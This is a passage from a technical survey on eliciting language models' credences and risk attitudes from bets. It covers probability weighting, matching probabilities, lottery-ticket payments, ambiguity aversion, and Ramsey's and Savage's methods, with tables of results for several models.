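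In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". They first matched each phrase to a number by finding the stated chance at which each model was indifferent between the two when both offered the same prize. For most models γ rose, although the phrases were supposed to mean the same as the numbers. The match was only approximate because they rescaled the numbers for each pair of phrases to add up to 100%. If a model treated two phrases as 30% and 90%, the analysis would count them as 25% and 75%.

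Jia and colleagues used a different weighting formula, so their α is not comparable with γ. But their older results show that a prompt can easily reverse the distortion. GPT-4 Turbo weighted a stated 10% probability as about 7% without a persona and about 13% with a persona that had random demographic traits. Gemini 1.0 Pro shifted in the opposite direction, from about 13% to 6%. A person's age or education doesn't affect a lottery's odds, so these shifts are hard to explain as changes in belief.

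### Models' probability judgments can be incoherent

None of this rules out distorted belief, because language models also give incoherent probabilities when no bet is involved. In an early study, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked about each event and combination separately and checked the answers against identities such as

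P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B).

The left side tended to come out too high, as it does for people. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment in which a person imagines N cases and combines the result with a prior expectation of strength β. If the underlying probability is p, the average judgment is

N/(N + 2β) · p + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, 10% becomes 17%, 50% stays the same, and 90% becomes 83%. Someone who looked only at long-shot bets could easily mistake this for probability weighting, since a γ of 0.70 also turns 10% into 17%. But that γ turns 50% into 46% and 90% into 78%. The sampler's judgments of an event and its complement still add up to 1, whereas the weights for 10% and 90% add up to about 0.95. A researcher who knows the utility function can therefore tell the two apart by offering bets on both sides of an event.

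The sampler does break additivity when there are more than two possibilities, because it gives every judgment the same upward push. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports this pattern for a model called Jev. When asked separately about three mutually exclusive labels, Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. Its probabilities for a label and its negation were much closer to coherent.

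In other recent results, how coherent a model's probabilities look depends on the test. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether models ever rated "A and B" as likelier than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases, and Mistral Large did in 10%. But all five failed 28% to 33% of the checks on whether a probability moved in the right direction as a factor in the description increased. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) suggests that a model's internal representations may contain more coherent probabilities than its answers do. If so, incoherent answers would not show that the model acts on incoherent beliefs.

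*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for interpreting bets. It compares problems that state every chance with problems that do not. Seven models estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate prompts, they estimated the probability of each possible hidden cause, such as a careless news source, and the probability of the event given each cause. The direct estimate should equal the average of the estimates given each cause, weighted by how probable each cause is. When the problem was a calculation from stated chances, the two matched almost perfectly for every model. When models had to turn words into numbers and reason through several linked claims, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was large enough to turn 50% into 69%. Across all the problems with hidden causes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each had an average gap within 2 percentage points.

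Distorted belief is therefore an unlikely explanation when a current model faces a simple gamble with a stated chance, but it is a serious possibility when the model has to estimate the chance itself, as it does in most bets worth studying. Potash also varied the wording and found that some of the incoherence was only instability across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap but leave much of Gemini's.

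### Designs that separate attitude from belief

In the simplest design, the researcher asks the model how likely an event is, asks in a second context how likely it is not to happen, and measures certainty equivalents for bets on each side in further contexts. If the decision weights are 0.19 and 0.71, reported chances of 10% and 90% point to an attitude, while reported chances of 19% and 71% point to a distorted belief. Because a model can copy a chance from the prompt, it is better to use one that the model has to work out, for instance from a list of 40 colored balls of which 4 are red. The design assumes that the model bets on the belief it reports, which may not hold if the belief shifts when the prompt includes payoffs.

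Varying the prizes while holding the event fixed separates the decision weight from the utility function. If the model has a power utility function, the researcher should vary what it gets for losing as well as for winning. Suppose one agent has linear utility and gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, while another has power utility with σ = 0.8 and no probability weighting. Both value an even chance of 100 coins or nothing at about 42 coins. If losing pays 50 coins instead of nothing, the first values the gamble at 71 and the second at 74, a difference that a fine enough price list can detect. This method shows how much weight the model gives the event, but not whether that weight comes from attitude or belief.

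To go further, the researcher can compare known chances with unknown ones. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, call their approach the source method, where a source is a group of events that depend on the same kind of uncertainty. With tomorrow's temperature in Paris as the source, it works as follows:

1. Find the temperature at which the model is equally willing to bet on "above" and "below" for the same prize. Each side then has a credence of 0.5.
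2. Split both halves in the same way, which gives four ranges with a credence of 0.25 each.
3. Check that the model is equally willing to bet on any of the four. If it isn't, the credences are wrong or the model treats some ranges differently, and the method does not apply.
4. Measure certainty equivalents for bets on one, two and three ranges, and use the model's utility function to convert them into decision weights.
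5. Do the same for stated chances of 25%, 50% and 75%, and compare the two sets of weights.

The model in the earlier example is risk neutral when it knows the chances but pays only 40 coins for a 100-coin ticket on either side of an event. The source method assigns a credence of 0.5 to each side and attributes the missing 10 coins to the model's attitude toward this source of uncertainty.

Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, divides the same choices differently. Wakker writes the weight of an event as w(B(E)), where w is the weighting function for known chances and B(E) is a belief component. To find B(E), the researcher looks for the known chance that has the same weight as the event. In the example this is 40% for each side, so the belief components add up to 0.8. Wakker does not require them to add up to 1, and they include any dislike of unknown chances.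 An observer who wants a credence should therefore not take B(E) for one without checking both sides. When the sum falls short, choosing between the two accounts takes an assumption: the source method's is that a model equally willing to bet on either side thinks them equally likely. (Comparing bets with the same prize also makes the weighting of known chances cancel out, as the next section explains.)

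### Is weighting a legitimate attitude?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational agent may weight probabilities. Besides credences and utilities, Buchak's agents have a risk function, r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For a gamble with two outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the credence in getting the better outcome. An agent with r(p) = p maximizes expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the agent gives more weight to how badly things could go, without believing that they will go badly.

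Neth illustrates the appeal of Buchak's theory with a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They often also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory can't allow both choices, whatever the utility function, because the first requires 0.11·u($1 million) to exceed 0.10·u($5 million) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Buchak's theory allows both. For example, let r(p) = p², and let the utility of $5 million be 2, of $1 million 1 and of nothing 0. The certain $1 million is then worth 1 and the first gamble 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

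Defenders of expected utility reply that such an agent will abandon its own plans. Suppose it chooses the certain million, then learns that the draw did not fall in the 89% where both options pay the same. It must now choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble is worth 1.65 to it, so it wants to switch. If it foresaw this, it would pay in advance not to receive the information. Another reply is that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing. If the utilities reflect that difference, expected utility theory can explain both choices, but an observer who can redescribe outcomes this freely can explain almost any choice.

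Some non-linear fits are irrational even under Buchak's theory. An agent has the same risk function for gains and losses, so if r(p) = p for gains, a 10% chance of a loss must also count as 10%. The estimated weights for Qwen2.5 32B, 10% for gains and 14% for losses, break this rule unless the difference is an estimation error.

An observer measuring credence has to undo the weighting whether or not it is rational. Neth shows how to do this when the utility function is known. The observer finds a lottery with n tickets in which the agent doesn't care which ticket carries the prize, so the agent's credence that any given ticket will win is 1/n. Bets on k of the tickets then reveal r(k/n), and the observer inverts r to recover the credence behind any other bet. Bob, who pays 10 cents for a dollar bet on a fair coin, has r(0.5) = 0.1. If Bob's risk function is a power of p, a price of 40 cents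 for a dollar bet on another event implies a credence of about 0.76. This assumes that Bob has the same risk function for that event as for the lottery, an assumption the source method was designed to test.

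## Comparing bets that pay the same prize

The methods so far recover a credence by estimating how an agent values payoffs and weights chances, so errors in those estimates carry over to the credence. A simpler design avoids both estimates by offering a single prize and letting the agent choose which of two events the prize depends on. An agent that wants the prize should pick the event it thinks is more likely, however cautious or bold it is.

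### Why the prize cancels out

Suppose the agent receives X if the event it picked happens and Y if it doesn't, and it prefers X to Y. A bet on A has expected utility p(A)·u(X) + (1 − p(A))·u(Y), and a bet on B has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives

EU(A) − EU(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] · [u(X) − u(Y)].

The second bracket is positive because the agent prefers X, so the sign depends only on which event has the higher credence. The utility function changes the size of the advantage but not which bet has it.

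Probability weighting also leaves the choice unchanged, as long as the weighting function w rises with probability and is the same for both events. A bet on A is then worth u(Y) + w(p(A))·[u(X) − u(Y)], so the agent picks the event with the larger weight, which is the more likely one. Loss aversion doesn't change the choice either, because if Y is a loss, betting on the more likely event gives the gain more weight and the loss less.

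The size of the prize still affects how noisy the choices are. When the two credences are close, or the prize is worth little to the agent, one bet has only a small advantage in expected utility, and random variation can easily reverse the choice.

### Savage's two eggs

The statistician Leonard Savage used this kind of choice to define "more probable" in a book that first appeared in 1954. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines a person about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. Someone offers the person a dollar for correctly guessing that one of them is good. If the person stakes the guess on the brown egg, then the brown egg is, for that person, more probably good. The offer also replaces both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so the person has no other reason to care which egg is bad. (A later section covers bets where the agent does have such a reason.)

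Savage preferred this to asking the person directly, because an answer about probability might have no connection with anything else the person does. Savage also considered an intermediate method, asking what the person would do if offered the bet, and called it a compromise between economy and rigor for describing actual behavior. Nearly all bets with language models are of this kind, since the prize is hypothetical.

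To get from single choices to a consistent ranking of events, Savage assumed the following:

1. The agent can compare any two bets, and its preferences are transitive.
2. If two bets pay the same when some event happens, what they pay in that case doesn't affect the choice between them. Adding the same consolation prize to both bets therefore changes nothing.
3. The agent's ranking of the prizes does not depend on which event happens.
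4. The choice of event does not depend on what the prize is.
5. There is at least one outcome that the agent prefers to another.

*Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) contains the proof that these five assumptions are enough for a ranking that behaves like probability. Savage needed a sixth assumption to get numerical probabilities, roughly that the agent can divide the possibilities as finely as needed, for example by tossing a coin many times.

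The Allais choices in the previous section violate the second assumption. The method can still be useful for agents that choose that way, because *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (Machina and Schmeidler, 1992) derives subjective probabilities from choices without assuming expected utility.

### From a comparison to a number

A choice between bets on two uncertain events shows only which event the agent thinks is likelier. To get a number, the researcher replaces one of the events with a lottery of known chance. The agent then chooses between winning the prize if the remaining event happens and winning it if a random draw from 100 tickets picks one of k winning tickets. The value of k/100 at which the agent is indifferent is the event's matching probability. von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, point out that the matching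 probability doesn't depend on the agent's utility function or on how the agent weights probabilities.

As an example, suppose a model can win a prize if a smaller model correctly says whether 9,835,109 is prime. The researcher starts with 50 tickets and then halves the remaining range after each answer:

| Comparison | Winning tickets | Model's choice | Matching probability lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
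| 1 | 50 | Event | 0.50 and 1 |
| 2 | 75 | Tickets | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 62 | Event | 0.62 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 68 | Tickets | 0.62 and 0.68 |
| 5 | 65 | Tickets | 0.62 and 0.65 |
| 6 | 63 | Event | 0.63 and 0.65 |
| 7 | 64 | Tickets | 0.63 and 0.64 |

Seven comparisons are enough because they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 cases, and there are only 100 intervals of one percentage point.

The search is efficient but fragile. If the model had mistakenly taken the tickets in the first comparison and answered correctly from then on, the search would have ended between 0.49 and 0.50. With a language model it is better to use the search only to find the right region, and then to sample a few ticket numbers many times in both orders. In this example, the results for a model that favors whichever option comes first might look like this:

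| How often the model picks the event | 60 tickets | 70 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Event listed first | 85% | 43% |
| Event listed second | 43% | 9% |

The estimated matching probability would be about 0.685 if the event were always listed first and about 0.585 if it were always listed second. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, as in the section on position bias, gives 0.7 at 60 tickets and −1.3 at 70. The average crosses zero at about 63.5 tickets, consistent with the search result.

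The researcher then measures the matching probability of the opposite event, that the smaller model does not answer correctly. If that is about 0.365, the two probabilities add up to about 1, and it is reasonable to read 0.635 as the model's credence. The wording has to make the two events exhaustive, so that a refusal by the smaller model counts as one or the other.

People often fail this check. Von Gaudecker and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Dutch adults to choose between a bet that paid 20 euros if a stock market index performed in a certain way and one that paid the same if a wheel of fortune stopped in a certain section. For three pairs of an event and its opposite, the average matching probabilities added up to 0.86, 0.92 and 0.98 instead of 1.

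### Paying in lottery tickets

In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed a related device, which is to pay for bets in lottery tickets instead of money. Each of 100 tickets carries a 1% chance of the same prize, so an agent that ends up with s tickets wins with probability s/100. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, gives a short proof that this makes the utility function irrelevant. There are only two final outcomes, winning the prize or not, so the expected utility of any bet is

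u(nothing) + (expected number of tickets / 100) · [u(prize) − u(nothing)].

Expected utility rises linearly with the expected number of tickets, so an agent that maximizes it should be risk neutral about tickets, whatever its attitude to risk with money. The economists Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used such tickets in bargaining experiments in 1979 so that they would know the players' utilities without measuring them.

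The agent in the first section with a credence of 0.7 and a square-root utility function would pay only 49 coins for a bet that returned 100. If the bet returned 100 lottery tickets instead, it would give the agent a 70% chance of the prize, so the agent would find it as good as 70 tickets for sure. The number of tickets the agent would trade for the bet, as a percentage, is therefore the matching probability. Letting the agent choose how many tickets to stake would be less informative, because an agent that is risk neutral about tickets stakes all of them or none.

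Paying bets in lottery tickets also works for an agent that weights probabilities, provided it first combines the bet and the draw into one overall chance of winning. The method fails if the agent treats tickets as valuable in themselves. Language models may do this, handling "70 tickets" like 70 points. A simple test is to offer a choice between 45 tickets for sure and an even chance of 100 tickets or none. The gamble gives a 50% chance of the prize and the sure option gives 45%, so a model that reliably takes the sure option is not treating the tickets as chances of winning.

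### Matching phrases to known chances

Wang and colleagues matched phrases such as "likely" to numbers, which are matching probabilities. They offered $100 either with a stated chance, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points, or with a chance described only by a phrase, as in "likely to win $100". The table shows some of the results in percent, next to typical human readings of the phrases from an earlier study.

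| Phrase | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 88 | 83 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Likely | 80 | 42 | 5 | 65 | 50 | 46 |
| Possible | 60 | 36 | 5 | 55 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 50 | 35 | 36 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unlikely | 25 | 33 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Qwen2.5 7B ranked "likely" below "unlikely", an exception to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models agree on the order of the phrases.

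A figure below 5 means that the model usually preferred even the lowest stated chance, 5%, to the phrase. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini did this for "possible" and "uncertain". They may take these words to mean a tiny chance, or they may dislike bets whose chances the prompt does not state. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) suggests that people avoid verbal probabilities for the second reason. The figures for "likely" and "unlikely" offer a rough check, since the two phrases are close to opposites. They add up to 105 for people but only 53 for GPT-5 Mini and 48 for Gemini, so these matching probabilities probably understate what the phrases mean to the models. (The published prompt also listed the stated chance first, so position bias may have contributed.)

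The next table gives each model's parameters in Tanaka and colleagues' lotteries, first with numbers and then, after the arrow, with phrases in both options. Wang and colleagues did not report a second fit for the last two models.

| Model | σ | λ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.75 → 1.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.57 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 → 0.34 | 0.01 → 4.00 | 3.65 → 0.99 |
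| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 → 0.59 | 1.91 → 2.53 | 0.90 → 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 → 0.61 | 1.21 → 1.82 | 0.87 → 0.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 |

The curvature σ barely changed for some models, but λ and γ often changed a lot. The fitting program appears to have searched for λ only between 0.01 and 4.00, so the λ for Qwen2.5 7B went from one end of the range to the other.

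The rescaling described in the previous section often left the phrases far from the original chances, so Wang and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that models change their preferences when the same uncertainty is put differently. For Qwen2.5 32B, they replaced 10% with "somewhat likely" and 90% with "almost certain". The model's own matches for these phrases were 46% and 97.5%, or 32% and 68% after rescaling. The corresponding rescaled pairs were 26% and 74% for Llama, and 22% and 78% for Mistral. The second fit used the rescaled figures, but the prompt described a lottery in which one outcome was "somewhat likely" and the only other outcome was "almost certain", and it gave no way to reconcile the two. Even an agent with a fixed attitude to risk could therefore appear to change its attitude.

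Qwen2.5 14B had the best-matched phrases, at 11% and 89% for one pair and about 32% and 68% for the other, and its γ still nearly doubled. However, its first fit failed Wang and colleagues' standards for a reliable estimate. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether models have stable preferences, but they are still a good reason not to use risk parameters estimated from stated chances to correct bets described in words.

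### Comparing confidence without a prize

Comparisons can also be useful without any bet. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They compared each question with up to 15 others and turned the results into scores using methods for rating players in games. One of these, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each question a positive score s and assumes that question i is chosen over question j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

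They tested five models, all now superseded, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They judged the scores by a model's accuracy on the answers it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. The table shows the gain in percentage points over two ways of asking the model for a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Model | Gain over asking once | Gain over asking repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
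| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

These gains are slightly overstated, since they use whichever rating method worked best for each model. A likely reason for the gains is that models reuse a few round numbers when asked for a confidence. In earlier work, GPT-4 gave half of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and a comparison can separate two answers that would both get that number. Seeing the answers also helped, as GPT-4o's average fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when it had to judge which question was harder without seeing its answers. Asking for reasoning before each comparison made almost no difference.

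If the prompt offers no prize, the researcher doesn't have to worry about whether a prize has utility for the model. But the ranking is then based only on the model's reports, so Savage's objection applies that it may not match what the model would do if something depended on its answer. The researcher can add a prize with one more sentence in the prompt, such as "You win 100 points if the answer you choose is correct". If the model's choices then followed the same ranking, that would be evidence that it acts on its reported confidence.

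Shrivastava and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that the lowest in each set was 0 and the highest was 1, which means the scores are not probabilities. One answer would score 0 even if the model were nearly sure of every answer. If the bets paid a prize, a researcher could set the scale by adding lotteries for the same prize to the tournament, with 10, 20, 30 and so on winning tickets out of 100. An answer that ranked between the lotteries with 60 and 70 tickets would have a matching probability between 0.6 and 0.7.

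### Known against unknown chances

The most serious problem with matching probabilities is ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown chances. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they think red and black are equally likely in both. Yet many would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. Their matching probabilities for red and black in the unknown urn therefore add up to less than 1.

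The cancellation fails here because the agent treats the two sides of the comparison differently. Comparing two events with unknown chances is safer, but it only ranks them.

Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested shared Qwen3-4B's preference for known chances. When offered a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions, they chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. This shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily extreme ambiguity aversion. A model that thinks the urns are equally good but always breaks ties in favor of the known urn would make the same choices, and might switch if that urn had 24 red balls instead of 25. Measuring a matching probability for each color would show how strong the preference is. It would also show whether the model expects the unknown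 urn to contain fewer red balls, which could explain its choices because the bets paid only on red.

Suppose the event in the earlier example has a matching probability of 0.56 and its opposite 0.28. These add up to 0.84, which is 0.16 short of 1. One possible explanation is that the agent has a range of credences rather than a single one, and judges each bet by the least favorable probability in that range. The range for the event would then be 0.56 to 0.72 (1 minus 0.28).

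Schmidt's mixing bets test for such a range. The agent chooses between a chance q of the prize if the event happens, a chance 1 − q if it doesn't, and a chance q·(1 − q) either way. An agent with a single credence p never needs the third option. The first is better if p is above 1 − q, and the second is better if p is below it. The agent with the range from 0.56 to 0.72 sees these chances of winning:

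| q | Bet on the event | Bet against it | Mix | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.16 | Against |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.24 | Mix |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.24 | Event |

This kind of agent prefers the mix whenever 1 − q lies within its range, so varying q reveals both ends of that range. For some other kinds of ambiguity-averse agent, the mix reveals only part of the range. Offering a language model all three options at once could distort the result, because Buchanan and Foster found that a third option can change how a model chooses between the first two. Offering the mix against one bet at a time avoids this problem.

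An observer who wants a single credence can also assume that the matching probability m is a linear function of the credence p, m = a + b·p, for every event that is neither impossible nor certain. Von Gaudecker and colleagues make this assumption and require that a is not negative. Under this assumption, the matching probabilities of an event and its opposite are not enough to determine the credence. For example, matching probabilities of 0.56 and 0.28 fit a credence of 0.67 with a = 0 and b = 0.84, but they also fit a credence of 0.78 with a = 0.17 and b = 0.5.

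A researcher can recover the credences by using three events, exactly one of which must happen, if each matching probability equals a + b times the credence. Suppose the three matching probabilities are 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17, and each adds up to 0.90 with the matching probability of the event not happening. The credences in the three events sum to 1, so 3a + b = 1.00. The credences in an event and its opposite also sum to 1, so 2a + b = 0.90. Therefore a is 0.10, b is 0.70, and the credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three matching probabilities also sum to 1, so a researcher who checked only that sum would have accepted all three as credences, though all three are wrong.

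### Inconsistent choices and unwanted prizes

If a model prefers a bet on A to a bet on B, B to C, and C to A, no set of credences fits its choices. Shrivastava and colleagues found occasional cycles of this kind. Their rating methods give every question a score anyway, so a researcher should look for cycles before computing the scores. Noise alone should produce a few. If three events were equally likely and a model chose at random between each pair, its three choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle is a problem only if the model makes each of the three choices in a clear majority of runs, whichever option is listed first.

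A model can also be inconsistent by having more than one switching point. With the phrases that Wang and colleagues first tried, some models switched back and forth between the phrase and the stated chance as that chance rose. Qwen2.5 7B even preferred a 15% chance of 100 dollars to an option described as "extremely certain" to win it. Wang and colleagues then chose shorter phrases, so their published matches come from wordings the models handled more easily.

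Another check is to compare an event with a broader one that includes it. A coherent agent cannot think a model is more likely to answer correctly in under 100 words than to answer correctly at any length. In von Gaudecker and colleagues' data on people, the narrower event had the higher matching probability in 14% of comparisons.

Finally, the model may be indifferent to the prize, in which case its choices depend only on noise or the position of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses this as an objection to Savage's definition, since someone indifferent between all outcomes could still think one event more likely than another. If the model would rather not have the prize, its choices will reverse the order of its credences.

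However, the design only requires the model to prefer winning the prize to not winning it, and a general tendency to do well at whatever task the prompt sets would be enough. Researchers can test for this preference by offering a choice between a bet that wins the prize on 60 tickets and one that wins it on 40. A model that doesn't reliably choose the 60 either doesn't prefer winning or hasn't understood the offer, and its other choices should not count as evidence of its credences.

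Repeating the measurement with different prizes tests Savage's fourth assumption. If the matching probability is 0.64 for 100 points and 0.50 for a million dollars, either something besides credence is affecting the choices or the credence has changed. Savage allowed that a person might choose differently for a dollar than for a penny, because a penny might not be worth careful thought. A model could likewise change its estimate if it reasons for longer when more is at stake, so researchers should compare the length and content of its reasoning across prizes before attributing the difference to the prize's value.

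## Ramsey's method for measuring utility and credence from bets

Same-prize bets reveal an agent's credence but not how much it values anything. Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, describes a way to measure both credence and utility from choices alone, without a lottery of known chance. The observer finds an event that the agent considers equally likely to happen or not, uses bets on it to build a utility scale, and then uses that scale to infer credences from bets on other events.

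Ramsey thought the usual method of offering bets for money was sound in principle but inexact. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) lists his reasons: an extra pound may not always be worth the same to a person, people may like or dislike betting itself, and the offer of a bet may change their opinion. A utility scale solves only the first problem.

### Finding an event with a credence of one half

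A proposition is ethically neutral if its truth or falsity does not itself matter to the agent. In Bradley's version, P is ethically neutral if, for every other proposition Q, the agent finds "P and Q", "not P, and Q", and Q alone equally good. For most people, "there is a dust storm on Mars" is ethically neutral, but "my team will win" is not. A later section covers bets on propositions that are not neutral.

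Suppose N is neutral and the agent prefers 100 coins to nothing. The observer offers a choice between 100 coins if N is true and 100 coins if N is false, with nothing otherwise in either case. If the agent doesn't care which bet it gets, and p is its credence in N, then

p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0) = p·u(0) + (1 − p)·u(100),

which simplifies to (2p − 1)·[u(100) − u(0)] = 0. The agent prefers 100 coins, so the second factor is not zero, and p must be one half. As in any same-prize comparison, the observer doesn't need to know what either prize is worth.

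Some philosophers doubt that any proposition is truly neutral. Bradley thinks nearly neutral propositions are enough. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a version of Ramsey's theory that does not need neutral propositions.

### Building the utility scale

Bets on N let the observer compare differences in value. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a bet that pays a if N is true and d if it is false, and a bet that pays b if N is true and c if it is false. Each payoff has a probability of one half, so

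u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), and therefore u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d).

Going from b to a is worth as much to the agent as going from d to c. If b and c are the same amount, the second bet is a sure payment, and its utility is halfway between the utilities of a and d.

Utility has no natural zero or unit, so the observer can set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The agent from the first section, with a square-root utility function, finds a sure 25 coins as good as a bet on N that pays 100 or nothing. This puts 25 coins at 0.5. Each new point then serves as a prize in later bets:

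| Bet on N pays | Equally good sure amount | Utility of that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 100 or 25 | 56.25 | 0.75 |
| 56.25 or 25 | 39.06 | 0.625 |
| 56.25 or 39.06 | 47.27 | 0.688 |
| 56.25 or 47.27 | 51.66 | 0.719 |

The observer can draw a straight line between the last two points to estimate that 49 coins has a utility of 0.70, without assuming a square root or any other formula. The observer can also extend the scale upward. The agent finds a sure 100 coins as good as a bet on N that pays 400 coins or nothing, so 400 coins has a utility of 2.

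### From the scale to a credence

To measure the credence in some other event E, the observer finds the sure amount that the agent considers as good as a bet on E. Expected utility theory then gives

credence in E = [u(sure) − u(lose)] / [u(win) − u(lose)].

If the agent is indifferent between a sure 49 coins and a bet that pays 100 if E happens and nothing otherwise, its credence is (0.70 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.70. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would infer 0.49.

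Other prizes should give the same credence. If the bet pays 25 coins when E does not happen, the agent should be indifferent between the bet and about 72 coins for sure. That amount has a utility of 0.85, so the credence is again (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If the credence changes with the prizes by more than measurement error can explain, the agent doesn't meet the method's assumptions.

### What the method assumes

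Ramsey assumed that people act to maximize expected utility, and called this a useful approximation. Bradley argues that Ramsey was using this theory of choice to measure belief, not trying to prove the theory. Ramsey left out many details because filling them in would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

Bradley reconstructs the conditions under which the method works. The agent must be able to rank all the options consistently, its choices must not depend on which half-probability neutral event the observer uses, and for any two prizes there must be a third halfway between them in value. If these and a few more technical conditions hold, the utility scale is unique except for its zero and unit. The credences are ratios of utility differences, so they don't depend on the choice of zero or unit.

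Preferences also have to stay the same across bets, because the scale combines answers to many choices. If a model is more cautious when it bets on E than when it bets on N, the observer will mistake the extra caution for a lower credence.

A prize must also keep the same value from one bet to the next. In the table, 25 coins is first a sure payment and then the consolation prize in a bet. An agent that is disappointed to lose may value the 25 coins less in the second case. Bradley gives hot chocolate as an example of something whose value depends on circumstances, since it is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot day.

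The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* adds that the definition presupposes that credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1. An agent that dislikes unknown chances may break this rule, so the observer should measure credences in both E and its opposite, as with matching probabilities.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised a different problem. Ramsey's bets can offer any outcome as a prize, such as sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. To take such a bet seriously, a person would have to believe that the experimenter controls the weather, so the measurement would change the beliefs it was meant to measure. Bradley replies that the experimenter can ask which bet the person would prefer if both were reliable. The answers then depend on how well people judge their own preferences, but people don't have to report a degree of belief.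 Most studies of language models already use hypothetical bets of this kind.

The most doubtful assumption is expected utility maximization itself. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, points out that people violate even much weaker rules. In one experiment, most people chose the second of these lotteries:

| | Chances and payoffs |
|---|---|
| First lottery | 5% chance of $12, 5% chance of $14, 90% chance of $96 |
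| Second lottery | 10% chance of $12, 5% chance of $90, 85% chance of $96 |

The first lottery gives at least as good a chance as the other of winning any given amount or more. Neth argues that people who choose badly here still have credences, so a method of measuring belief should not require them to be perfectly rational. Neth's alternative uses only bets with the same prizes, and needs just one pair of outcomes where the agent prefers one to the other. But it requires very finely divided events, whereas Ramsey's method requires very finely graded prizes.

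### Agents that weight probabilities

Ramsey's method can go wrong without any obvious sign when an agent weights probabilities. Bob, an example from Neth's 2019 paper, values money linearly but pays only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if he wins a fair coin flip. An observer who already knows Bob's utility function and uses Ramsey's formula would infer that his credence in winning is 0.1.

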